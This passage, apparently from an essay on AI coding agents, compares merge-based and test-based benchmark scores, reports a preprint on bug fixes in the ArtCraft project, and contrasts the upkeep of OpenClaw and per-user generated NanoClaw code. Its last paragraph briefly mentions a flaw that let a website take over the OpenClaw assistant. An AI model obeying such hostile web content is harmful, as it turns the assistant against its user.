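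Newer models still often fall short of this standard. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, which uses tests to grade changes, the weaker model GLM-5.3 resolved more than 95% of the tasks. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so not all of that gap comes from the stricter standard.

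The best evidence so far on the upkeep of whole systems comes from ArtCraft. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) describes a preprint in which Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch examined the project's first six weeks. Between 30% and 40% of the changes were bug fixes. The seven original apps had about 300 contributors each by then. Popular projects from before AI took about three years to reach that number. Sobania and Briesch don't say whether people or agents fixed the bugs.

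Upkeep gets harder still if every user has a different program. Eini compares two AI assistants, OpenClaw and NanoClaw. OpenClaw has about half a million lines of code, the same for everyone. NanoClaw has about 500 lines, and a model adds whatever else each user needs. When someone found a flaw in OpenClaw that let a website take over the assistant, its developers could fix it once for all users. A similar flaw in NanoClaw's generated code might affect only some users, and each copy would need its own check and repair.
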